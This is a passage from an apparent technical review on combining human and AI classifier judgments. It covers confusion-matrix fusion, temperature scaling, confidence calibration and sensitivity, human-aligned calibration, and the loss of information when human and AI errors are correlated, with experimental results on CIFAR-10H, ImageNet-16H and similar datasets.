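With ten categories, the method needs 100 matrix entries and one temperature. The entries can be estimated by counting, so if the person called 3 of 5 dogs "dog", the entry for that label on dogs is 60%. But an estimate from five dogs is very uncertain, and a matrix for 16 categories has 256 entries to estimate.

Kerrigan and colleagues therefore start from a Dirichlet prior, a standard way to state beliefs about a set of probabilities before seeing data. The prior adds imaginary observations to the count. If it adds 20 imaginary dogs, 18 of them labeled correctly, then the 5 real dogs, 3 of them labeled correctly, bring the estimate to 21 out of 25, or 84%. Their prior assumes that the person is equally accurate on every category and makes each possible mistake equally often. They set that accuracy to the classifier's accuracy on its training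 data, which requires no labels from the person.

They estimate the temperature in a similar way. Their prior for its logarithm is a bell curve centered on 0.5, which corresponds to a temperature of about 1.65 and reflects the usual overconfidence of neural networks. They then choose the most probable temperature given the prior and the labeled cases, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. They also tried averaging over all plausible temperatures, which gave lower error in some cases but needed more labeled data and computing.

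With these priors, about ten photographs with known answers were enough for the combination to be more accurate than either the person or the classifier alone. Ten photographs spread over ten categories provide about one example of each, so the matrix is still almost entirely the prior. The formula then in effect treats the person as equally reliable on every category and gives the classifier more weight when it is more confident. This already provides much of the gain in accuracy, and it relies on probabilities that the classifier learned from a separate, much larger training set.

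Kerrigan and colleagues also prove that, given conditional independence, the average error in the products φ_ij m_j is at most the sum of the matrix error and the classifier's calibration error. More labeled cases can remove the matrix error but may not remove the calibration error, because a single temperature cannot correct every kind of miscalibration.

Two alternatives differ in flexibility and in how much data they need. The one-parameter version replaces the matrix with a single number, the person's overall accuracy. It can be fitted with very few cases but is often less accurate, because it cannot represent a person who is good at recognizing dogs and poor at recognizing cats. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, fits its own weights for the person's label and the classifier's probabilities. The formula with temperature scaling is a special case of logistic regression,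 so logistic regression can correct for some patterns that the formula misses. It was more accurate than the formula on the ImageNet-16H photographs described below, but only after several hundred labeled cases, and it remained less accurate on the CIFAR-10H photographs.

Another version needs no correct answers. It uses expectation-maximization (EM), which starts from a guess at the matrix and temperature and then alternates between two steps. The first step applies the formula to every photograph to get a probability for each answer. The second treats those probabilities as partial correct answers and re-estimates the matrix and temperature from them. The steps repeat until the estimates settle. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene used the same idea in 1979 to estimate observers' error rates without knowing the truth. The method works because two sources that err independently mostly agree when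 they are right. It needed more human labels than the version with correct answers, but the combination was more accurate than the person or the classifier alone.

### What the experiments found

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs labeled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 photographs in ten categories, each labeled by about 50 people. ImageNet-16H has photographs in 16 categories with four levels of added visual noise, and Nalisnick and colleagues count 28,997 labels from 145 people. For each photograph, the researchers drew one human label at random. They fitted the matrix and temperature on 70% of the photographs, measured errors on the other 30%, and averaged the results over repeated random splits.

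On CIFAR-10H, the person was wrong 4.62% of the time, the network ResNet-164 was wrong 6.10% of the time, and their combination was wrong 2.85% of the time, which is 38% fewer errors than the person made alone. On the least noisy ImageNet-16H photographs, the error rates were 9.99% for the person, 11.1% for the network VGG-19, and 6.62% for their combination, which is 34% fewer errors than the person made alone.

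Kerrigan and colleagues also report fits that used about 5,000 labeled photographs, and in these fits the same two combined error rates were 2.78% and 6.03%. The table gives their error rates in percent. The "labels only" method combines the two parties' answers using a confusion matrix for each party.

| Photographs and network | Person | Network | Labels only | Label and raw probabilities | Label and calibrated probabilities |
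|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-110 | 4.62 | 11.28 | 4.70 | 4.40 | 3.83 |
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-164 | 4.62 | 6.10 | 4.71 | 3.05 | 2.78 |
| CIFAR-10H, PreResNet-164 | 4.62 | 5.00 | 4.36 | 2.90 | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10H, DenseNet | 4.62 | 3.25 | 3.39 | 2.22 | 2.01 |
| ImageNet-16H, VGG-19, least noise | 9.99 | 11.10 | 6.78 | 7.52 | 6.03 |
| ImageNet-16H, VGG-19, second level | 14.07 | 12.58 | 9.01 | 9.02 | 7.89 |
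| ImageNet-16H, VGG-19, third level | 22.99 | 15.51 | 14.07 | 12.59 | 11.62 |
| ImageNet-16H, VGG-19, most noise | 39.76 | 22.07 | 21.89 | 19.45 | 19.63 |

The combination with calibrated probabilities had a lower error rate than either the person or the network alone in every row, and also in four further tests with the GoogLeNet network. Adding ResNet-110 lowered the person's error rate from 4.62% to 3.83%, even though ResNet-110 alone made more than twice as many errors as the person. On the noisiest photographs, people were wrong 40% of the time, but adding their labels still lowered the network's error rate by more than two percentage points.

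Combining labels alone was no better than following the more accurate of the person and the network in three of the four CIFAR-10H rows, as expected from the argument about voting. It worked better on ImageNet-16H, presumably because the person and the network were strong on different categories. Calibration lowered the combination's error rate in 11 of the 12 tests, all except VGG-19 on the noisiest photographs.

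Apart from sampling error, the rational benchmark for these two signals is at least as high as the accuracies implied by the last column. It is probably somewhat higher on ImageNet-16H, where logistic regression was more accurate given enough data.

Kerrigan and colleagues also measured how closely the combined probabilities matched actual frequencies. With ResNet-164, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.4 points for the combination and 1.9 for the calibrated network. But on the noisiest ImageNet-16H photographs, the gap was 8.5 points for the combination and 7.3 for the network. The person's and the network's errors were also most strongly related at that noise level, and the formula does not account for this dependence.

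Calibrating the network by itself may not give the best combination either. Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-16H experiment at a range of temperatures, and the best-calibrated network never gave the best combined predictions. They then simulated doctors diagnosing skin lesions alongside a network that saw only an image. The best-calibrated network gave the best combination when the simulated doctor saw the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location but not the image. It did not when both saw the same image, because the formula then counts shared evidence twice. These findings are compatible with the table, since correcting a large overconfidence can help even if a different temperature is ideal for combining. An analyst with enough labeled cases could choose the temperature that makes the combined answers most accurate.

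Nalisnick and colleagues also identify a problem that no choice of temperature can fix. A confusion matrix averages over all the photographs of a category, so the label "dog" gets the same weight whether the person recognized the animal at once or guessed. They prove that the combined probabilities can therefore fail to match actual frequencies within groups of cases that the person can tell apart, even when the person's internal judgment is well calibrated.

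The fitted matrix in these experiments combines many workers' labels and describes a typical worker, because each worker labeled only about 200 photographs in CIFAR-10H and 50 at each noise level in ImageNet-16H. Kerrigan and colleagues also fitted the method to each worker separately and found similar performance. They caution that both datasets involve classifying images. They also report that combining two networks, with one giving only labels, often failed to improve on the better network, and they suspect this is because two networks make mistakes that are too similar.

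The networks in the table are designs published between 2015 and 2017. Most of them were roughly as accurate as the people they were paired with, which is when combining helps most. Current image classifiers are far more accurate, so the table's error rates can't be used to estimate how much a person's label would add to one of them. The formula applies to any classifier that outputs probabilities, however accurate it is.

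### Several people, and people who cost money

For decades before the 2021 method, researchers used confusion matrices to combine the judgments of imperfect judges. Many of their methods are called Bayesian classifier fusion, which means merging several classifiers' outputs by Bayes' rule. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) extended one of these methods to judges, human or machine, whose performance changes over time. The 2021 method added a classifier's probability for each case, and later work has built on it in several ways.

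*On Subset Selection of Multiple Humans To Improve Human-AI Team Accuracy* (Singh, Jain and Jha, 2023) extends the formula to several people. Each person has a confusion matrix, and the formula multiplies the classifier's probability for each answer by one matrix entry per person. Suppose a second person with the same matrix as the first looks at the photograph and says bear. The probability of a bear rises from 25% back to 73%, and the probability of a dog falls to 26%.

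Adding people can lower accuracy, according to *Combining Human AI Predictions*, the project's web page. An extra label can't hurt an ideal decision-maker, but it can make the formula less accurate because the formula treats each label as independent evidence and relies on estimated matrices that may be wrong. Singh and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that chooses whose labels to include for each case.

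That algorithm needs everyone's labels before it can choose among them, which is wasteful if the people are doctors. In *PLACO*, Mallela, Kumar and colleagues (2026) choose whom to ask before anyone has answered. They predict each person's label from the classifier's probabilities and that person's matrix. In the bear example, the chance that the person will say dog is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 35.5%. The chance of bear is 51.5%, so the predicted label is bear. This prediction adds no evidence about the photograph, because everything it uses about the photograph comes from the classifier. They use it only to estimate which group of people would be worth the cost of asking, and then ask that group for real labels. They report accuracy similar to or better than that of earlier methods at a much lower cost.

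*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) also selects a group of experts for each case, but it starts from a conformal prediction set. This is a list of possible answers long enough to contain the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 95%. The method still assumes that the experts' answers are independent of one another.

### Learning as the cases arrive

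All these methods fit a matrix to past cases before use. *Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction* (Showalter, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a method that updates its estimates after every case. The method also predicts which answer would get the most votes from a full panel of experts, rather than the true answer. This suits a hospital that treats its radiologists' majority view as the standard but cannot have all of them read every scan.

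One method treats the classifier's probabilities as imaginary votes. If the classifier is worth five votes, probabilities of 0.6 for bear, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for cat become 3, 1.5 and 0.5 votes. If two experts then say dog, it has 3.5 votes and moves ahead of bear. The method learns how many votes the classifier is worth and how to calibrate it for each category. It keeps requesting expert votes until the estimated probability of predicting the panel's choice correctly passes a threshold. In one test, the photographs changed from clean to very noisy after 1,200 cases, and the method responded by requesting more human votes. It treats the experts as interchangeable, so it chooses how many to consult but not which ones.

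### Modeling dependence directly

Another approach drops the assumption of conditional independence and estimates how the parties' judgments are related. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2021) does this for several sources that each report probabilities, using a new distribution that allows their outputs to rise and fall together. Fusion under independence is a special case of this model.

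*Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for combining a classifier's probabilities with labels from experts who don't give probabilities. It assumes that each expert has unseen probabilities for the possible answers, and that these are correlated with the other experts' and the classifier's through a multivariate normal distribution. As votes arrive, the method learns which experts tend to agree, then asks the expert whose vote would most reduce uncertainty about the panel's choice. On chest X-rays labeled by five radiologists, it predicted every panel decision correctly after asking 2.55 radiologists on average, while a version of Showalter and colleagues' method needed 3.16.

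A version of the 2021 formula never predicted every panel decision correctly, even with labels from all the experts. Ignoring dependence may not be the cause. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the formula is not designed to predict a majority, so it can pick one dissenting expert's label over the label two others agree on. Their experiments measure agreement with the panel, so they also don't show which method would come closer to the truth.

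Modeling dependence takes many more parameters. For 16 categories, five people and one classifier, the table of variances and correlations in Kelly and colleagues' model has 4,095 separate entries. Their experiments used two to four categories, and they suggest that larger problems would need a simpler structure for the correlations.

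## How does a person's confidence become a usable signal?

Asking people how sure they are can separate a confident answer of "dog" from a guess, which a confusion matrix cannot do. Their stated confidence is seldom an accurate probability, so an analyst has to measure how often people are right when they say "quite sure" before combining their answers with other evidence.

### Asking for confidence

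The simplest method is to ask people to rate their confidence in words. The workers who labeled the ImageNet-16H photographs chose low, medium or high. Other researchers ask for a number, either the chance that the person's own answer is right or the chance of a particular outcome. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. A participant who answered 10% was in effect 90% sure that the cell was not a blast.

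People have little reason to report their confidence carefully unless something depends on it. The experimenters therefore offered a $4 bonus and set each person's chance of winning it at one minus their average Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If someone believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30 and stating 50% gives 0.25. A lower score means a better chance of the bonus, so people do best by stating the probability they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

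Many plausible incentives are not proper. In one experiment in *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), participants predicted people's incomes and could bet up to ten coins on each answer, winning or losing the amount they bet. To win the most coins on average, a participant should bet all ten whenever their answer is more likely right than wrong, so someone who is 55% sure should bet the same amount as someone who is 95% sure. The betting did not significantly improve calibration.

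### Converting ratings into probabilities

The most direct method is binning, which groups ratings into ranges and replaces each rating with the share of answers in its range that were right. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used judgments from neuroscientists who rated their confidence on a slider from 1 to 100. Their answers were right 63.2% of the time for ratings up to 33, 66.5% for ratings from 34 to 66, and 81.9% for higher ratings. Accuracy was therefore nearly the same across the lower two-thirds of the slider, and even answers in the lowest third were right more often than not.

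Binning is unreliable when some bins hold few cases. Isotonic regression reduces the problem by requiring that accuracy never fall as confidence rises. If four equally large bins show accuracies of 55%, 60%, 58% and 70%, the method merges the two that are out of order and assigns both an accuracy of 59%.

A smooth curve needs even less data. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* uses one that is linear in log-odds:

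log-odds of the outcome = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β

An α below 1 means the person's stated confidence is too extreme, and β corrects a general lean toward one answer. When β is zero, the correction is the temperature scaling that Kerrigan and colleagues applied to neural networks, with a temperature of 1/α. The novices began with an average α of about 0.28. At that value, a stated confidence of 95% corresponds to an actual frequency of about 70%, and 99% corresponds to about 78%.

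Ordered probit handles ratings in words by assuming that every judgment comes with a hidden, continuous degree of certainty that follows a bell curve. The person reports "low", "medium" or "high" depending on which cutoffs that certainty passes, and the analyst estimates the cutoffs from the data. A larger model can then relate the hidden certainty to the AI's confidence on the same case. Yáñez and colleagues fitted a close relative, the ordered logistic model, when they adapted a Bayesian combination method that Steyvers and colleagues published in 2022.

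All these conversions need past answers known to be right or wrong. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 trials or more, so analysts commonly fit one curve for a whole group.

### Calibration and sensitivity

A conversion can correct calibration, but it cannot add metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of sensitivity is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about correctness.

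Suppose Anna and Ben are each right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, and each works with an AI that is right 80% of the time and gives only its answer. Their errors are independent of the AI's.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 99% on half the cases, 85% on the rest | 75% on every case |
| Actual accuracy at each level | 90% and 60% | 75% |
| Average calibration error | 17 points | 0 |
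| AUC | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Team accuracy, taking stated confidence at face value | 75% | 80% |
| Team accuracy after recalibration | 85% | 80% |

If Anna's stated confidence is taken at face value, she always seems more reliable than the AI, so a rule that follows the more confident party always follows her and does worse than the AI alone. After recalibration, the rule follows Anna when she says 99% and the AI when she says 85%. Her AUC remains 0.70 because recalibration doesn't change the order of her confidence ratings. Ben always states the same confidence, so no formula can turn it into a signal of when to follow him.

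The Brier score mixes the two properties. Before recalibration, Anna scores 0.200 and Ben scores 0.188. Lower scores are better, so Ben ranks higher even though Anna's confidence is more useful. Recalibration lowers her score to 0.165.

### A regression that weights judgments by confidence

Yáñez and colleagues combine judgments with a logistic regression, which learns from past cases how much each teammate's confidence is worth. For a choice between two options, the equation for one person and one machine is

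log(p / (1 − p)) = β_I + β_H x_H + β_M x_M

Here p is the probability that the first option is correct. x_H is the person's confidence, with a plus sign if they chose the first option and a minus sign if they chose the second, and x_M is the same for the machine. The β values are fitted weights, and β_I accounts for any general bias toward one option.

Suppose β_I is 0, β_H is 0.8 and β_M is 1.5. If the person picks the first option with a confidence of 3 and the machine picks the second with a confidence of 1, the sum is 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9, which makes the first option 71% likely. If the person's confidence were only 1, the sum would be −0.7 and the first option would be 33% likely, so the team would choose the machine's answer.

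This regression resembles Bayes' rule for independent sources, which also adds each source's evidence on the log-odds scale. The regression assumes that the evidence is proportional to stated confidence and estimates the proportion from the data, so it recalibrates and combines confidence in one step. Each additional person or machine adds a term, and a multinomial version handles more than two options. Yáñez and colleagues also tried a function that moves a teammate's confidence toward a constant when that confidence is uninformative. Neither this function nor terms for interactions between teammates improved the results.

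Their first test used ImageNet-16H photographs at two noise levels and five neural networks. On the noisier photographs, where most of the networks were more accurate than people, adding a person to a team of one or two networks always raised accuracy. The teams with a person did just as well when the researchers gave every judgment the same confidence, so confidence was not the reason for the gain.

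The second test used BrainBench, in which the task is to tell the real abstract of a neuroscience paper from a version with altered results. In the test, 171 experts made 503 judgments on 100 pairs of abstracts that GPT-4 had helped to create. Three sizes of Llama 2, an openly available language model from 2023, did the same task. Each model chose the abstract with the lower perplexity, meaning the text it could predict more easily, and the difference in perplexity served as its confidence. The models were more accurate than the experts, who were right about 70% of the time, yet adding a person improved all seven possible teams of models.

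This time confidence mattered. When it was removed, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams without one, which fits the earlier argument about voting with fixed weights. The regression also outperformed the adapted Bayesian model on BrainBench and took seconds to compute, whereas the Bayesian model would have taken 12 to 13 days. Yáñez and colleagues suspect that the Bayesian model lost information by reducing the slider to three levels. They deliberately chose language models that were not the best available, because a person may have nothing to add to a vastly superior one.

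### When the less accurate AI is the better partner

Sensitivity matters for the AI's confidence as well. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) calculate how much it matters by modeling a person who is right a constant share c of the time and an AI that is right a share θ of the time. The AI's confidence, in log-odds, follows one bell curve when its answer is right and another when it is wrong. The two curves are d standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

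The ideal person follows the AI only when its confidence is high enough to make it more reliable than they are. The pair is then right with probability

c [θ Φ(r) + (1 − θ) Φ(r + d)] + θ [1 − Φ(r)], where r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2

and logit means log-odds. The first bracket is the share of cases in which the AI's confidence falls short, so the person decides. The last term covers the cases in which the AI's confidence is high enough and its answer is right.

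Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people who watched three-second animations of colored dots and named the most common of four colors. Each person answered, saw the answer and confidence of one of five AI assistants, and could then revise their own answer. They saw the correct answer after every trial. The table compares the results with the formula for a person who is right 55% of the time, which was the participants' average accuracy before advice.

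| AI accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula, with c = 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

People who worked with the 55% AI ended up more accurate than people who worked with any of the first three 66% AIs. When an AI's confidence almost reveals which of its answers are wrong, the person can take over exactly those cases. The advantage disappears if the person can only guess at random, because then they should always follow the AI.

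An AUC of 0.99 is extreme, and real systems require a choice between accuracy and sensitive confidence less often than the experiment suggests. When Li and Steyvers examined 102 variants of language models on a reading comprehension benchmark, the more accurate ones also tended to have more sensitive confidence, with a correlation of 0.84. But the effect does appear in real data. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers simulated 4,000 pairings of a person and a network on ImageNet-16H, replacing each confidence rating with the average accuracy of answers given that rating and following whichever party was more reliable. More sensitive confidence from either one raised the pair's accuracy, and people whose ratings separated their right and wrong answers well could contribute more than people who were more accurate.

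### How reliable is the confidence of language models?

An image classifier outputs probabilities, but users of a language model often have only the confidence it states in words or numbers. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for an answer and a probability on each of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Newer models have since replaced these.

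Five of the 15 scored worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among four options and always says 25%. But a perfectly calibrated model can also score worse than that. If it is right 60% of the time and always says 60%, it scores 0.24. A fairer comparison is with the score a model would get by always stating its own accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so always saying 82.7% would have scored 0.143, and its varying confidence improved on this by 0.040. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, which is 0.103 better than always saying 70.5%. The person's confidence was a better guide to which answers were right, though one tester is weak evidence about people in general.

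Calibration error alone doesn't show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports AUC, which does. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with its behavioral consensus, or how consistently it answers. Their calibration errors were nearly the same, 0.036 and 0.043, but consensus was more than twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

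Small models can be much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that have been trained to follow instructions state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity encodes a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy, which is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. An analyst who can sample a model repeatedly or read its internal activity may therefore get a better signal than a user who only asks the model how confident it is.

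### Calibrating the AI for the person who uses it

Even a perfectly calibrated AI can be hard to use for someone who has private confidence. Suppose a doctor and a program each judge whether patients have a disease, and an old scar on a scan tends to mislead both. The table shows the share of patients who have the disease in four groups of equal size.

| Doctor's suspicion | Program reports 40% | Program reports 60% |
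|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% |
| High | 70% | 40% |

Suppose a program reports either a 40% or a 60% chance of disease, and a doctor's suspicion is either low or high, with all four combinations equally common. When the program reports 40%, the disease is present in 10% of low-suspicion patients and 70% of high-suspicion patients. When it reports 60%, the rates are 80% and 40%. The program is calibrated, because each pair of rates averages to the chance it reports. The doctor's suspicion is informative too, because the disease is more common when suspicion is high (55%) than when it is low (45%). The best decisions diagnose the disease only in the 70% and 80% groups and are right 75% of the time. But they require a highly suspicious doctor to diagnose the disease when the program reports 40% and rule it out when the program reports 60%, which no sensible-looking rule does. The best rule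 under which a higher reported chance never makes a diagnosis less likely is right 70% of the time.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, call a decision rule monotone if higher confidence, from either the person or the AI, never makes a positive decision less likely. They argue that rational people use monotone rules, but prove that in infinitely many situations every monotone rule is worse than the best rule, even when the AI gives the exact probability for the features it can see.

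Their remedy is human alignment. The AI's confidence is aligned with the person's if the outcome is at least as frequent whenever one party's confidence is higher and the other's is no lower. Perfect alignment guarantees that some monotone rule is optimal. If violations of alignment are no larger than α, and a right decision earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, the best monotone rule scores at most 2.5α less than the optimal rule.

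Calibrating the AI separately within each level of the person's confidence is enough for alignment. In the example, the program would report 10% or 80% to a doctor with low suspicion, and 70% or 40% to a doctor with high suspicion. Either doctor could then diagnose the disease whenever the number exceeds 50%. This works only if the doctor states a suspicion before seeing the program's number and there are enough past cases at every level of suspicion to estimate the frequencies.

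Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first checked the theory against 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people on four tasks. People with advice outperformed the AI alone only on the best-aligned task, naming the city in a photograph. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so the researchers urged caution until someone ran an experiment on a single task.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people for a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile, and revised the guess after seeing a calibrated AI's probability. By choosing which cards players saw, the researchers varied how well the AI's confidence aligned with the players' own. When players' first guess was not the best one, they were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to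 the best one in the two well-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned group.

That gap may overstate the effect of alignment, because the groups saw different evidence as well as differently aligned advice. A fourth group gives a cleaner comparison because its players saw the same kind of cards as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's probabilities for each level of player confidence. The recalibration cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and made players about 2 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was already the best one but weak otherwise.

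### Can people learn to be better calibrated?

Another option is to train the person instead of adjusting the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Caplin and colleagues in which people whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from AI than others of equal ability.

Ma and colleagues compared their betting scheme with two other methods. One asked people to explain why their answer might be wrong, and the other showed them their past confidence beside their past accuracy. Both lowered calibration error, but people found the first mentally demanding. The researchers then trained 57 people with the feedback method, had them predict incomes with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and compared them with 60 people who had no such training.

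The trained group was more accurate in the end and rejected correct advice less often, but it accepted wrong advice as often as the untrained group. Trained people more often followed whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, so they made more errors when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Part of their advantage probably came from practice. The feedback session gave them 20 extra questions with answers, and they were already more accurate than the untrained group before seeing any advice.

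Working with an AI also changes people's confidence without any training. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), 270 people predicted incomes alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 80.4%, while the participants were right 64% of the time unaided. Their confidence moved toward the AI's and stayed there after the AI was gone, though less so when they learned the right answer after each question. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports that this shift worsened calibration for the majority, who had already been overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a related result by Fernandes and colleagues, in which AI help improved people's performance but widened the gap between how well they did and how well they thought they had done. An analyst should therefore collect a person's confidence on each case before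 showing the AI's answer, and refit the conversion after people have worked with the AI for a while.

The same drift can improve calibration if the AI is less confident than the person. The novices who judged blood cells practiced with a network that was 94% accurate, and then worked without it. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the network's answers. Only the first group became better calibrated. Its average α rose from 0.29 to 0.55, so a stated probability of 95% corresponded to an actual frequency of about 83% instead of 70%.

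But these novices had lowered their confidence overall, without getting better than the other groups at telling which cells were difficult. This could help someone who mentally weighs their own certainty against an AI's. It adds almost nothing for an analyst who already converts confidence with a fitted curve, because the curve would have made the same correction.

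## How much is lost when people and AI make the same mistakes?

Separate fitted curves can correct a doctor's confidence and an AI's, but neither curve shows whether the doctor and the AI make mistakes on the same patients. When they do, the second opinion partly repeats the first, so it is less useful, even to an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how much their mistakes overlap.

### How many independent opinions is a group worth?

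Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose n forecasters estimate the same quantity equally well, and the errors of any two of them have correlation r. If each forecaster's error has variance v, the error of their average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent forecasters would have variance v/m. The two are equal when

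m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.4, two forecasters provide as much information as 1.43 independent ones, and ten provide as much as 2.17. A group of any size provides less than 1 divided by the correlation, or 2.5. Clemen and Winkler called such upper bounds "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) say in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* that one more correlated expert usually brings very little new information.

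The same arithmetic works for yes-or-no decisions in a simple Gaussian model. Each source gives every case a score. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on +a when the true answer is yes and on −a when it is no. The source answers yes when its score is above zero, so it is right with probability Φ(a). A source that is right 80% of the time has an ability a of 0.84. The best way to combine two equally able sources is to add their scores and answer yes when the sum is above zero. The combined answer is right with probability Φ(a√(2/(1 + r))), where r is the correlation between the two sources' scores among cases with the same true answer.

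| Correlation of scores | Correlation of mistakes | Worth in independent sources | Best combination is right | Oracle is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 88.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 1.43 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 81.9% | 88.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The second column is the correlation between whether the person is wrong and whether the AI is wrong, which a researcher can measure directly by counting mistakes. It is lower than the correlation of the scores, and the literature uses both, so a "correlation of 0.4" can mean quite different amounts of overlap.

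Shared mistakes lower both the rational benchmark and the oracle bound. The gap between them stays near 8 points until the correlation is high, so an analyst who looks only at the gap will not notice that the second source has lost most of its value. Adding more sources doesn't restore that value. Even an unlimited number of sources that are each right 80% of the time, with scores correlated at 0.4, would together be right only 91% of the time.

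A formula that wrongly assumes the two sources' errors are independent still leads to the best decisions in this example, because two equally able sources should get equal weight whether or not their errors are correlated. But its probabilities are too extreme. At a correlation of 0.4, when the formula gives a combined probability of 95%, the correct figure is 89%.

Some of the loss arises because the person and the AI exchange conclusions instead of evidence. Suppose a doctor and an AI each base their score on ten equally informative facts about a patient, and four of the facts are the same. Their scores then have a correlation of 0.4, and adding them gives as much information as about 14.3 separate facts, because the four shared facts count twice. Someone who saw all 16 separate facts could weight them equally, which in the 80% example would raise accuracy from 84.3% to 85.7%. Amin and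 colleagues similarly describe overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. In their model, this share stays roughly constant as the AI improves, as long as the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of sources.

Language models that judge other models' work make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The models' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have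 been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges with a correlation of 0.21 provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Choosing judges with different developers, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. A person may therefore be worth adding to a group of AI systems, even when another AI would be more accurate, if the person makes mistakes on different cases.

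### Two people, two machines, or one of each

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They had collected the ImageNet-16H judgments for this purpose, with at least six human labels for each of 4,800 images (1,200 photographs at four levels of noise). Five neural networks classified the same images. The researchers retrained each network on noisy images for four different lengths of time, so that some versions were worse than people and some were better.

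Their model drops the assumption of conditional independence. For every image, the person and the network each have a hidden score for each of the 16 labels. The right label's score is higher on average than the others, and the person's and the network's scores for the same label are correlated. The analyst sees the network's probabilities, which its scores determine, but only a label and a confidence rating from the person. The researchers fit the model to images with known answers. The fitted model then gives a probability for each label on new images, along with an estimate of the correlation.

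Steyvers and colleagues derive the accuracy of any pair from this model. With L possible labels, it is

accuracy = ∫ Φ(x)^(L − 1) φ(x − R) dx

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. This is the chance that the right label's combined score, centered on R, beats L − 1 wrong labels' scores centered on zero. If the person's ability is a_H and the network's is a_M, both measured in standard deviations, then

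R = √((a_H² + a_M² − 2r a_H a_M) / (1 − r²))

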